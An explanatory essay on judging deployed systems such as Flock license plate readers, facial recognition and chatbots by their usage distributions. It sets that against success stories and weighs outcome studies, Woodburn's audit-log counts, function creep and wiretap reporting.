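# Judging Deployed AI by What It Is Mostly Used For

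## What it means to judge a system by its usage

Judging a deployed AI system by its usage means looking at everything people have done with it over some period and calculating what share went to each purpose. Advocates and critics more often argue from single cases, which can be a poor guide to how the system is mostly used. Plate readers, for example, are camera systems that record passing vehicles and their license plates in a searchable database. Police departments and vendors present them as a tool against serious crime, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in May 2026 that one school police force in Georgia had run more than half of its searches to check where pupils live.

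A success story is a single case, chosen by an advocate, in which a system helped achieve something valuable. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the chief executive of the best-known plate reader company defends the product by citing the breakup of a child trafficking ring and the hunt for the thieves in a $12 million jewelry heist. An officer looking up a former partner's car is also a single case, but one chosen by a critic. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your …* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes the wide attention that both kinds of case have drawn. Neither kind comes with a denominator, the total number of times the system was used, so a news story about one solved kidnapping can read the same whether there were ten searches or ten million.

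### The usage distribution

Suppose a log holds *N* recorded uses of a system over a stated period, and *n*ᵢ of them served purpose *i*. The share of that purpose is

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / *N*

and the full set of shares, one for each purpose, is the system's usage distribution. The shares add up to 1 as long as whoever sorts the log gives every use exactly one purpose.

Software engineers call this the operational profile, which *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) credits to a 1993 work by Musa. They care about it because a fault that nobody triggers does no damage. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recounts an old finding that about a third of the faults observed in nine large IBM products each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a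 hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2.

The same weighting applies to language models. Zhao cites tests in which GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. If those scores carried over to daily use, someone who asked the easier kind of question nine times out of ten would get right answers about 87 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite mix would get them about 59 percent of the time.

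The period matters because habits change once a tool is in service. If a department ran 10,000 searches in its first year, none of them about noise complaints, and 1,000 in the following month, half of them about noise, then noise accounts for under 5 percent of searches over the whole span but 50 percent over the last month. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), which also builds its profile by dividing counts, acknowledges that adding new counts to a running total updates the profile only slowly.

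A share describes the log it came from exactly, but as a forecast of next month's use it has an error, which is large when the log is small. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which replaces each share with a range. If *m* of the *M* uses in a log are of one kind, the range runs from *m*/(*M* + *s*) to (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is a small constant that sets how much weight prior belief gets. With *s* = 2, one use in a log of 20 gives a range of about 5 to 14 percent. A thousand uses in a log of 20,000 is the same share, but both ends of its range round to 5.0 percent.

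This leaves open what counts as one use. Suppose a police department's plate reader log for one month shows three kinds of work. Detectives investigating a kidnapping ran 600 searches for two people. Officers investigating 39 car thefts ran 100 searches for 48 people. The department also opened ten files, one for each local school, and used them to run 300 searches on 150 parents it suspected of living outside the district.

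| Purpose | Searches | Investigations | People searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 600 (60%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Car theft | 100 (10%) | 39 (78%) | 48 (24%) |
| School residency | 300 (30%) | 10 (20%) | 150 (75%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |

The department used its cameras mostly for a kidnapping if we count searches, mostly for car theft if we count investigations, and mostly to check on parents if we count people. Counting searches shows where officers used their queries, counting investigations shows what kind of police work relied on the tool, and counting people shows whose movements the police looked at. A percentage is nearly useless without its unit, because a department defending its contract would be tempted to quote the share of searches and an opponent the share of people.

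Chatbot usage can be counted in even more ways, including by messages, conversations, users or tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. One programmer whose AI agent works through the night may use more tokens than hundreds of people asking for recipes. The system's main use would then be coding if measured by tokens, but recipes if measured by users. Counting tasks also requires defining what one task is. In Zhao's example of a customer-support chatbot, resolving a single billing dispute can take several exchanges, and whoever is counting has to decide where the task starts and whether to include abandoned conversations.

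Reports can just as easily omit the denominator. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, complain that people who cite a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely say 11 percent of what, for whom or under which conditions. *N* can only be the number of *recorded* uses. Zhao lists reasons why records of deployed language models are inadequate: important kinds of task may appear only a few times, privacy limits what an analyst can link to a person, and the users who leave feedback are not a fair sample of all users.

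### Three kinds of system and who holds their records

A plate reader photographs each vehicle that passes a roadside camera. Software turns the plate into text and stores it with the time, the place and features such as the vehicle's make and color. The system compares new plates with a hot list, for example of stolen cars or vehicles linked to missing children, and alerts officers to a match. Officers can also search the stored records for a vehicle. Flock Safety counts 7,000 of the more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies as customers, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. An agency can share its cameras with individual agencies, with those within a certain radius or with agencies across the country, so an officer in one town can often search records from the cameras of thousands of other agencies.

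Flock Safety runs the database, though its customers own the camera data. An audit log automatically records who ran each search, when, over which cameras and for what stated reason, which the officer types or selects in a reason field. Rankin and Lauer report that by January 1, 2027, police customers must also tie each search to a case code, with an override for emergencies. Flock saves the entry in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search covered, so an analyst who pools logs from many agencies must remove the duplicates, or *N* will count some searches more than once. Hot list alerts are not searches, so a distribution drawn from search logs leaves them out.

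How much an outsider can see depends on the version of the log. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects released logs, describes three. An agency's log of its own searches has the most detail, including officer names, plates and case numbers. Its network log covers searches that other agencies ran on its cameras and hides names and plates. Some agencies also post a version online with even less detail. Anyone can request the logs under public records laws, but agencies often resist. The network log used to include more information. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, Flock cut the information in its logs after several departments released them without blacking out the plates.

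Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with stored photographs and scores how alike they are. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, which checks whether the face is the owner's. Police generally run one-to-many searches. An officer submits a probe photo, perhaps a still from a bank's camera, and the software ranks the most similar faces in a gallery. *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Finklea, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes the FBI's system, whose main users are state and local police. A search returns between 2 and 50 candidates from a store of mugshots, 20 by default. A person then has to compare the faces, and the rules forbid an arrest based on the search result alone. Federal investigators have also used outside services that search billions of photos. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies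 for Congress, reviews these in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023).

Whoever runs the face search software keeps the record of each search, and that may be a police department, the FBI or a company. An agency that uses someone else's system may have no count of its own searches. In June 2021 GAO reported that only one of fourteen agencies using outside systems in criminal investigations knew which ones its employees used. The public mostly learns the numbers when an auditor asks for them or a law requires the police to report them.

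General-purpose chatbots and agents have no set job. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude sends what a user types to a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which writes a reply. Agents add tools to such a model. Inside Privacy, summarizing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes agents as systems that "can plan, reason, and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks". Individuals, employers and schools use both chatbots and agents, and software developers build them into their own products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

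Here the record is the conversation itself, which the company holds. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. In accounts that an employer or school manages, the administrator may be able to read, export and delete conversations, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. Much of the record is also short-lived. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it needs them for legal or security reasons or has already separated them from the account. By default, Anthropic also deletes everything that passes through its API within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and it has agreements with some customers to retain nothing.

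Outsiders have no equivalent of the public records request for chatbot conversations. They depend on usage analyses, in which a company classifies a sample of its users' conversations and publishes only totals. The company also has to infer the purpose of each conversation from the text, because users don't enter a reason beforehand the way police officers do when they use a plate reader system.

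### Four questions

Four questions about a system each need their own kind of evidence: what it can do, what people use it for, whether that use works, and whether the rules permit it. Someone who argues that license plate readers are worth having because they find kidnapped children is treating these questions as one.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a system can do something. Benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, show this more methodically. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, having an ability, from performance, displaying it on a given occasion. A failed test therefore proves less than a passed one. Neither result shows how often people use the ability. Zhao makes this point about benchmarks, noting that their designers pick the tasks, often hard ones chosen to expose weaknesses, while users bring their own.

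Audit logs and usage analyses are the evidence of what people use a system for, because they start from all recorded uses or a sample of them.

Judging whether a use works requires comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the effect as a person's ability to reach a goal after using the system minus their ability before. It also allows a second baseline, what the same person could do unaided at the same moment. The choice of baseline matters because a pupil may write a better essay with a chatbot than without one and still have learned nothing by the end of the term. A search log contains neither of the quantities being compared. EFF's count of residency checks doesn't show how many of the families lived outside the district, or whether the school could have found out by asking for a lease.

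Schwartz and Waters sort the evidence differently, into three layers, each with a medical analogy. Benchmarks resemble lab results, pilots and incident reports resemble case reports, and long-running studies across many sites resemble epidemiology. The third layer covers both how people use AI and what the consequences are. It helps to separate the two because researchers can learn about use from logs with little effort, but they need a study to learn about the consequences.

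Whether an individual use is permitted depends on a law, a contract or a department's policy, so the answer can differ between states. Illinois, for instance, bars police from other states from searching its cameras over immigration offenses or abortion, so a search that is routine in an officer's own state can break the law if it includes Illinois cameras. Audits are the usual evidence of whether uses were permitted. The Austin Office of the City Auditor examined whether local police ran their license plate readers as the city's resolution and the department's own policy required. Such an audit could find that every search was permitted even if none had helped solve a crime.

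A usage distribution gives every use the same weight, and this is the main reason it cannot settle a system's worth alone. Write *v*ᵢ for the average good that a use for purpose *i* does, less the harm. The average value of a use is then

*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*v*ₖ

where *k* is the number of purposes. Zhao's formula for the probability that a program fails has the same shape, with a 1 in place of *v* for each input that makes the program fail and a 0 for the rest. A success story is evidence about one *v*, usually a large one, and leaves its *p* unknown. The usage distribution supplies every *p* and no *v*. A smoke alarm that has gone off ninety-nine times for burnt toast and once for a fire may well have earned its price, and somebody who knows only the 99 percent has no way to tell.

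## What success stories and outcome studies establish

The Whitewater Police Department in Wisconsin lists 44 cases involving Flock cameras in *Significant WPD Flock cases from October of 2023 to February of 2026* (2026). In one, officers were looking for two runaway juveniles who had threatened to kill themselves rather than go back to their father. The officers worked out which car the pair might be in and found it on a camera in La Crosse, where police recovered both juveniles from a Walmart parking lot. In another, people had shot at a car after a house party, and the cameras led to three arrests. Thirteen of the cases are hit-and-run crashes, including some in which drivers hit a fire hydrant, a light pole and a street sign.

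The entry about the runaways shows that plate readers can help find missing children. The 44 cases amount to about one every 19 days, but the police don't say how many searches they ran. Forty-four would be a good result from 100 searches but a poor one from 50,000.

The list also doesn't show what would have happened without the cameras. In August 2025 officers found a stolen car abandoned near the camera that had recorded it. A neighbor might have reported the car the next morning, or it might have sat there for a month.

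A success also doesn't show that police needed all the access they had. In the fall of 2024, Whitewater detectives could not find two suspects wanted for sexual assault, so they entered the suspects' plates on a hot list and waited for a camera to alert them. This did not require a stored record of where everybody else had driven. A hit-and-run search does need stored pictures, though usually only from around the time of the crash.

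Critics' cases have the same gaps. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, has documented at least 31 innocent drivers whom police stopped, and sometimes held at gunpoint or jailed, because of plate reader errors. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases, and that most of the rest came from human mistakes such as entering the wrong information. These cases prove that the harm happens, but calculating how often it happens would require the number of stops that began with a plate reader. The roughly 20 billion plates that Flock's cameras scan each month are the wrong denominator, since hardly any of those scans lead to a stop.

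An AI company might defend a general-purpose chatbot by citing a theorem its model proved. The proof shows that the model can do mathematics at that level, but not how many conversations involve mathematics, whether mathematicians would soon have found the proof anyway, or whether everyone needed access to the model for a few people to find it. A promise that future models will cure diseases is even weaker evidence, because that success hasn't happened yet.

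### When a rare use outweighs the rest

The best defense of the rare success is that even a use that makes up half a percent of the total can outweigh all the others when we multiply each use's share by its value and add the results. Suppose a police department runs 10,000 searches in a year, and we score each purpose in points, as the good an average search does minus the harm.

| Purpose | Searches | Points per search | Total points |
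|---|---|---|---|
| Abducted children | 50 (0.5%) | +400 | +20,000 |
| Stolen cars | 3,000 (30%) | +2 | +6,000 |
| No clear reason | 5,000 (50%) | −1 | −5,000 |
| Checking where pupils live | 1,950 (19.5%) | −4 | −7,800 |
| All searches | 10,000 | +1.32 | +13,200 |

The department is better off with the system than without it, even though almost 70 percent of these searches serve purposes that do more harm than good. A critic can therefore cite that figure accurately without answering the argument.

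The 20,000 points, however, could all come from one search that brought home a child who would otherwise have stayed missing, with the other 49 achieving nothing and the average still 400 points. The whole case for the system would then depend on whether that child would have been found without it. If an alert on highway signs would have found the child that evening, the first row drops to zero and the total becomes −6,800.

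One can also answer the advocate without disputing the numbers. If police can tell beforehand which searches are for abducted children and stolen cars, a rule can permit only those, which almost doubles the total, to 26,000 points. The advocate compared having the system with not having it, but a city council can also choose which uses to allow. The usage distribution is directly relevant to that choice because it shows how much of the activity a narrower rule would remove.

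The cost of the cameras and any harm from photographing every passing driver don't depend on how many searches police run. If together they total 20,000 points, the system is worth having under the rule, which yields 26,000, but not with open access, which yields 13,200.

The strength of the reply depends on how well the rule sorts searches. The rule prevents 12,800 points of harm. If it wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of the searches for abducted children, it also gives up 20,000 × *f* points of good, so it provides a net benefit as long as *f* is below 64 percent. If a search for an abducted child is worth ten times as much, *f* has to stay below 6.4 percent. The more valuable the rare use is, the fewer wrongful blocks we can tolerate, which is a good reason to include an override for emergencies. The rule also fails if officers can type "abduction" and look up whomever they like.

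Reason Foundation describes one such proposal, the PEEPS Act, which the Institute for Justice drafted as a model for legislatures. It would require police to get a warrant to see where a vehicle had been more than 24 hours before the search, with exceptions that include stolen vehicles and emergencies.

A Wisconsin case shows what the time limit would do. In April 2025, Brown County deputies used Flock to locate the car of a man with an outstanding warrant. They needed only a recent sighting to find him, but the query also revealed his repeated, lawful trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. The deputies cited those trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, to justify searching his car for drugs.

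Another option is to restrict use by type of crime, as Detroit already does by limiting police facial recognition to certain serious offenses. Chatbots are harder to restrict by purpose, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question. A company can instead restrict who gets access to a chatbot's riskiest abilities, for instance by allowing only laboratories it has vetted.

### What Flock's totals rest on

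Flock Safety has tried to estimate a total rather than rely on individual success stories. Its paper *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* claims that police use the company's products to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. The company surveyed its customers between April and June 2023 and combined their answers with FBI data in a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors.

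Two academics oversaw the Flock study, and one, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later distanced himself from it. "I personally would have done things much differently," he said in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Nhan had found police departments' information too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics. He also said Flock had brought both academics in late, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls The*.

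Flock Safety's newer figures come from a survey it calls the Impact Census. *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) opens by complaining, fairly, that one side of the debate relies on success stories and the other on misuse cases. Nearly 700 agencies in 43 states answered the survey, perhaps a tenth of Flock's police customers. Agencies that formally track what the cameras contribute gave counts, and the rest estimated percentages. Flock's best-known result is that, where its technology is in use, it assisted in about 20 percent of cleared cases, meaning cases that police closed, usually with an arrest. That figure starts from the estimates of 307 agencies.

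Flock didn't simply average the 307 answers. It weighted each by the number of cases the agency had cleared, according to FBI data. If a department with 10,000 cleared cases puts Flock's share at 10 percent, and one with 100 cleared cases puts it at 50 percent, the weighted figure is

(10,000 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.50) / 10,100 ≈ 10.4 percent

where a plain average would have given 30 percent. Weighting is the right way to stop small towns from dominating the result. But the FBI supplies only the 10,000 and the 100, while the 10 and 50 percent are still what somebody at the department believed. If every agency guessed twice the true share, the result would be twice too high, however good the crime data.

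Flock's estimate of 10,000 missing people found each year has a similar weakness. The company scaled up the survey answers by population in two ways, getting 9,900 and 11,900. It then used a bootstrap, recalculating the totals 1,000 times with randomly redrawn sets of agencies, and got a range of 8,000 to 19,600. That range shows how much the estimate depends on which agencies were sampled, but not whether agencies credited Flock with people who would have turned up anyway.

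The broadest claim is that Flock supported about 1 million investigations in 2025. The count includes cases the technology helped clear, but also those in which it produced a lead, helped a neighboring department or merely answered a query. An investigation could therefore count as supported, though not solved, if an officer ran a plate and learned nothing useful. Flock itself calls the figures "directional estimates rather than audited totals". Its chief executive was less careful, according to the headline of CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026).

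Flock notes that its estimate also fits the FBI's finding that violent crime fell 9.3 percent in 2025. The national decline is weak support for the estimate, because it includes places without the cameras. Ingraham (2026) makes this complaint for the Institute for Justice in *How Flock is trying to take credit for the post-pandemic crime drop*.

Another comparison in the census mixes two different outcomes. Of 330 agencies, 42 percent said Flock was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area, and the company compares this with a national clearance rate of 9.2 percent for vehicle theft. Clearing a case generally means arresting someone, but Flock Safety acknowledges in its *Independent Study* (2026) that most stolen cars are recovered whether or not police catch the thief.

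### Studies with something to compare against

To learn what license plate readers add, researchers need to compare places or patrols that use them with similar ones that don't. The strongest design assigns the readers at random, and two randomized trials did this with readers mounted on patrol cars. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department program that rates crime prevention methods, describes both trials.

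In Northern Virginia in 2010, Lum and colleagues picked 30 small areas with a lot of car theft and randomly chose 15 for patrols with license plate readers. The other 15 got ordinary policing. Four officers each patrolled in half-hour stretches over 30 working days. In the 30 days afterward, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in car theft or in crime generally.

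In Mesa, Arizona, Taylor, Koper and Woods randomly divided 117 stretches of road that car thieves often used into three groups. A special auto theft unit patrolled 45 with plate readers and 45 checking plates by hand, and the remaining 27 had standard patrols. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the readers from that of extra police. Two weeks after the patrols, the researchers found no significant difference in vehicle thefts.

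On this evidence, CrimeSolutions rates license plate readers on patrol cars "Ineffective" at preventing crime, though the Virginia trial was small enough to miss a modest effect. Koper, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Do license plate readers enhance the initial and residual deterrent effects of police patrol?*, compared 785 patrols at 33 crime hot spots and found that officers with readers recovered more stolen vehicles. Those officers didn't make more arrests, and calls to police about new crimes came in just as soon after they left.

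Today's dispute is mostly about fixed cameras whose records police can search later. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) studied a network of nearly 100 in Charlotte, North Carolina. They used survival analysis, which estimates how likely police are to close a case by any given time after it opens. Police closed more car theft and robbery cases after the cameras arrived, especially where cameras were concentrated, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between cases. Reason Foundation adds that the number of cameras in an area had almost no relationship to how many cases police solved there. *LPR Deployment in the Field*, from George Mason University's Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, describes "tentative evidence" for modest improvements.

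Atlantic City, New Jersey, put fixed license plate readers on every road into and out of the city. In *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, Shjarback and Sarkos (2025) used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break when the cameras start. They found fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes, but no drop in violent crime overall. Police solved a larger share of shootings, but the increase could be due to chance. Reason Foundation points out that the city began a separate crime-fighting program the same month the cameras started, so either could have caused the break in the trend.

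The choice of method can reverse a result. In Buffalo, New York, where police used camera-equipped roadblocks, violent crime fell in a simple before-and-after comparison but rose in an analysis that adjusted for the time of year.

The largest study so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, who summarize it in City Journal. They used Flock's records to identify the month when each of 216 agencies switched on its first camera. They then compared those agencies' monthly crime reports with reports from other agencies in the same population range. They put the number of comparison agencies at about 1,800, while Reason Foundation puts it at 3,108. Because agencies started at different times, a single national event is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the cameras.

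Suppose thefts fall from 100 a month to 80 in towns that get cameras, and from 100 to 90 in towns that don't. We would have expected 90 in the first group without cameras, so the estimated effect is a drop from 90 to 80, or about 11 percent. A before-and-after comparison of the towns with cameras would give 20 percent. The method assumes that thefts in both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the cameras.

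The actual estimate was also about 11 percent fewer vehicle thefts in the first year. Other property crime didn't fall as much, which makes a general improvement in those towns a less likely explanation. Clearances of vehicle theft rose about 16 percent, but the rise began in the months before the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, so the rise can't all be attributed to the cameras. Police cleared 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts nationally in 2023, and a 16 percent increase would bring that rate to only about 9.5 percent.

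The early rise in clearances should also make us a little less sure that the cameras caused the drop in theft, since extra detectives or patrols could have contributed to both. According to Flock, the drop was concentrated in places that had the most car theft beforehand. This may be because cameras help most where theft is worst, as the company concludes, but towns are also likely to buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and such years tend to be followed by better ones. Two libertarian outlets were more critical. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) says the paper did not demonstrate a causal effect, and Ingraham (2026), in *Do Flock cameras actually reduce crime?*, considers its limitations too serious for firm conclusions. Flock supplied the installation data but says it neither funded the research nor shaped the design or results.

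The study found that the cameras made no detectable difference to how many cars were recovered, though the typical car that police recovered came back about six hours sooner. Most recovered cars are found by their owners or by somebody who comes across them abandoned or crashed. This helps explain the impressive numbers in Flock's survey, since Flock can be "involved" in half of a town's recoveries without helping the town recover many more cars.

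Supporters and critics of police cameras both cite local comparisons, which usually lack a control group. *Case Closure Rate Following Flock ALPR Implementation Report* (2026) found that the share of robbery, assault, felonious assault and burglary cases that Cleveland police closed rose by 3.2 percentage points after Flock arrived, from roughly 16 to 19 percent (a relative increase of 20.4 percent). The increase was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the test can't rule out other causes, such as a new detective squad or a change in how police close files. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras haven’t* (2026) reviewed FBI data and found no matching rise in the share of crimes that Atlanta police clear. This evidence is no stronger than Cleveland's, because Atlanta's rate might have fallen without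 the network.

The studies provide moderate evidence that fixed cameras reduce car theft, weak evidence that they help police solve more crimes, and almost no evidence about abducted children. A study of monthly crime totals can detect an 11 percent change in car theft, but three kidnappings that ended well are too few to distinguish from normal variation. The studies also don't establish whether the cameras are worth the money. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025) reviewed many impact tests in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* and concluded that isolated findings like these can't settle that question, because a technology's effect depends heavily on how a department uses it.

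### Woodburn's full count

Few police departments publish their success stories and their totals together. The Woodburn Police Department in Oregon did so after the city council suspended the local cameras in November 2025. Its report, *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026), covers the system from the first camera in March 2025 to the shutdown and includes 18 success stories alongside the totals.

The department produced the counts by downloading 2,805 rows of searches and other entries, grouping them by case number and reading the police reports to see whether Flock had helped. Excluding tests, officers had run about 2,480 searches for 354 investigations, or seven per investigation. The department had opened 1,910 investigations in that time, so officers used Flock in 18.5 percent of them. Only 115 of the 354 had a stated outcome. The department counted 81 of these as cases to which Flock contributed,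 including 16 that it cleared by arrest.

| Outcome of using Flock | Investigations | Share of 354 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by arrest | 16 | 4.5% |
| Cleared by other means | 10 | 2.8% |
| Warrant issued | 3 | 0.8% |
| Lead generated | 43 | 12.1% |
| Shared with other police | 3 | 0.8% |
| Car added to a hot list | 6 | 1.7% |
| Unable to locate | 34 | 9.6% |
| No outcome stated | 239 | 67.5% |

The department's summary reports that Flock contributed in 70 percent of investigations with a stated outcome, which is 81 out of 115. As a figure for all 354, it would be right only if the 239 undocumented investigations went as well as the documented ones. Without that assumption we can still put limits on the answer. If Flock helped in none of the 239, the share is

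81 / 354 ≈ 23 percent

and if it helped in all of them, the share is

(81 + 239) / 354 ≈ 90 percent.

The records alone can't narrow this range. The department assumes that Flock "likely did not contribute" when officers wrote nothing down, which would put the true share near 23 percent.

The records also suggest that officers are more likely to document an outcome when Flock helped. In September and October, they documented the outcome in 46 percent of the investigations that used Flock, and Flock had helped in 61 percent of those. In the rest of the period, they documented the outcome in only about 27 percent, and Flock had helped in about 77 percent of those. More cameras and more users in the later months could also have changed the results.

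The department also defined "contributed" broadly. It applied the term whenever officers added a car to a hot list, even if no camera detected it. A lead counted even if the investigation went no further. Counting only the cases that ended in an arrest, another kind of clearance or a warrant leaves 29, or 8 percent of the 354.

These counts also allow a rough check on Flock's national figure. Police cleared 26 investigations with Flock's direct help. If those were 20 percent of all the cases Woodburn cleared, the department cleared only 130 of its 1,910 investigations. That seems low, but some of the 239 unknowns may have been successes, Flock's survey defined assistance more loosely, and Woodburn's network was still growing.

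Reported felonies fell from 693 between March and October 2024 to 581 in the same months of 2025. The police say they don't know whether Flock's cameras contributed. They are right to be cautious, because in April 2025, when the town had one camera, felonies were already 25 percent lower than a year earlier.

The 18 success stories look more varied than the label suggests. In one, a camera alert led officers to the car of a man who had driven over his former girlfriend and evaded arrest for six months, which suggests the system has some use. In another, officers identified a suspected trespasser who turned out to have a legitimate reason to be there. Two of the 18 depended on plate readers outside Woodburn's Flock network, including a Motorola system in Idaho that helped police trace a driver who had killed a pedestrian.

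The department also describes ten "missed opportunities" after the shutdown, including a homicide and a runaway who stayed missing for over a month. The cameras might have helped in some of these cases. But while they were running, officers recorded 34 investigations in which they searched and found nothing, and there is no way to tell in which of the ten a search would also have failed.

Woodburn's network log records many more searches by outsiders. Between January and November 2025, 4,734 agencies ran 3,318,618 searches that included Woodburn's network, and 99 percent of the searches came from police in other states. Federal agencies ran 6,089. Only 306 searches covered Woodburn alone. Nearly all the others covered at least 310 networks, and the earliest ones included Woodburn before it had installed any cameras.

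The stated reasons reveal little about what all these searches were for. The department sorted them by length.

| Length of stated reason | Searches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 971 | 0.03% |
| 1 character | 56,886 | 1.71% |
| 2 characters | 218,604 | 6.59% |
| 3 characters | 467,375 | 14.08% |
| 4 or more characters | 2,574,782 | 77.59% |

More than a fifth of the searches had a reason of three characters or fewer, such as "inv" or a single period. Reasons in the longest category aren't necessarily more informative, since "investigation" has 13 characters and conveys no more than "inv".

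From August 8, Flock let the department see which searches had returned a result from Woodburn's cameras. In September, 1,077 of 324,102 searches returned one, or 0.33 percent, and in October the rate was 0.29 percent. These low rates show how seldom an outside search had anything to do with Woodburn, but they don't measure how often searches failed overall. A Border Patrol search in May, for example, covered 6,298 networks, and if it had found the car in one of them, the other 6,297 would still have logged a search without a result.

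The final weeks were close to an experiment in restricting access. On October 23 the department switched off National Lookup, the feature that let police across the country search its cameras for a plate. Agencies had run about 10,800 searches a day in September, but ran only about 93 a day in the first 13 days of November. The share that returned a result rose to about 24 percent, or 297 of 1,215. Searches had fallen by 99 percent, while results fell by only about a third, from 36 a day to 23. The drop in results was smaller partly because Woodburn's own officers were getting more than before. Results for other agencies fell by more than half, from 26 a day to 11. Some of those lost results may have come from urgent searches, such as for an abducted child, or all of them may have been routine checks, because the log doesn't record what became of those agencies' cases.

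## Mission creep and the earlier powers whose use was counted

Mission creep is the spread of a tool from the purpose that justified it to other purposes. Critics use the term when, for example, a town approves license plate readers to catch violent criminals and its school police then use them to check where pupils live. Proving the charge requires a record of what officials promised and a record of how people later used the tool. The second record rarely exists, but for a few older surveillance powers, someone had to keep one or chose to compile one.

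### Creep and ordinary growth

Scholars usually call mission creep "function creep", a term that hundreds of publications use each year, mostly without defining it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. A transformative change is one of kind, so a police department that doubles its searches for stolen cars isn't an example of function creep. The change is imperceptible if each step looks like a little more of the same, so nobody debates it. According to Koops, a law scholar, someone who makes the accusation of function creep is claiming that a series of small steps added up to something new, and is asking for the debate that never took place.

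The idea is older than this definition. The sociologist Gary Marx wrote about "surveillance creep" in the 1980s. In 1999, Dorothy Nelkin and Lori Andrews applied the phrase to DNA identification, as governments extended their databases from groups such as sex offenders to people convicted of lesser crimes.

The use of a plate reader network can expand in several ways. Police can give it a new purpose, such as checking school residency. They can keep the purpose but apply it to less serious offenses, as when cameras bought for murder cases are used to find out who knocked over a street sign. New users can get access, as when federal agents search a town's cameras. The vendor can also add new data, so that officers who could once look up only plates can look up faces. A count of uses by offense will show a new purpose and may show a shift to less serious offenses, but it can completely miss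 new users and new data.

If a city council debates residency checks in public and votes to allow them, that is not creep in Koops's sense, even if the decision is bad. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that creep should not be treated as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and we should expect people to repurpose them. A general-purpose chatbot is the extreme case, since it never had one proper activity to depart from.

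Usage figures for a single year cannot show mission creep, because creep is a change over time. Suppose 75 percent of searches under an anti-terrorism law concern drugs. If the share was 10 percent when the law took effect, investigators' use of it has shifted heavily toward drug cases. If the share was 75 percent from the start, there has been no creep, and the complaint should be about how politicians justified the law.

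### Wiretaps

The Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 let American police listen in on private conversations if a judge approved. Its supporters presented wiretaps mainly as a weapon against organized crime. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2004*, the act also requires officials to report the offenses under investigation, the location and cost of each wiretap, and the arrests, trials and convictions that directly result. The office publishes the results every year.

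In the early years gambling was the most common offense in wiretap cases, but drugs overtook it long ago. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, narcotics was the most serious offense in 79 percent of the 4,148 wiretaps authorized in 2015 and in 51 percent of the 1,735 authorized in 2025. The share was 39 percent in 2019.

The apparent shift by police away from drug cases may be mostly a change in paperwork. The table behind these percentages counts only the most serious offense listed on each application. If a prosecutor in a drug trafficking case puts conspiracy first, the wiretap isn't counted under narcotics. The office also gives a broader figure, which adds applications that cite drugs in combination with other offenses. That share was 76 percent in 2019, according to the passage that Drug Policy Facts' *Total Number of Wiretaps for Drug Offenses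 in the US* reproduces, and 83 percent in 2025. For 2025, the broader figure includes about 550 more wiretaps than the table's narcotics count.

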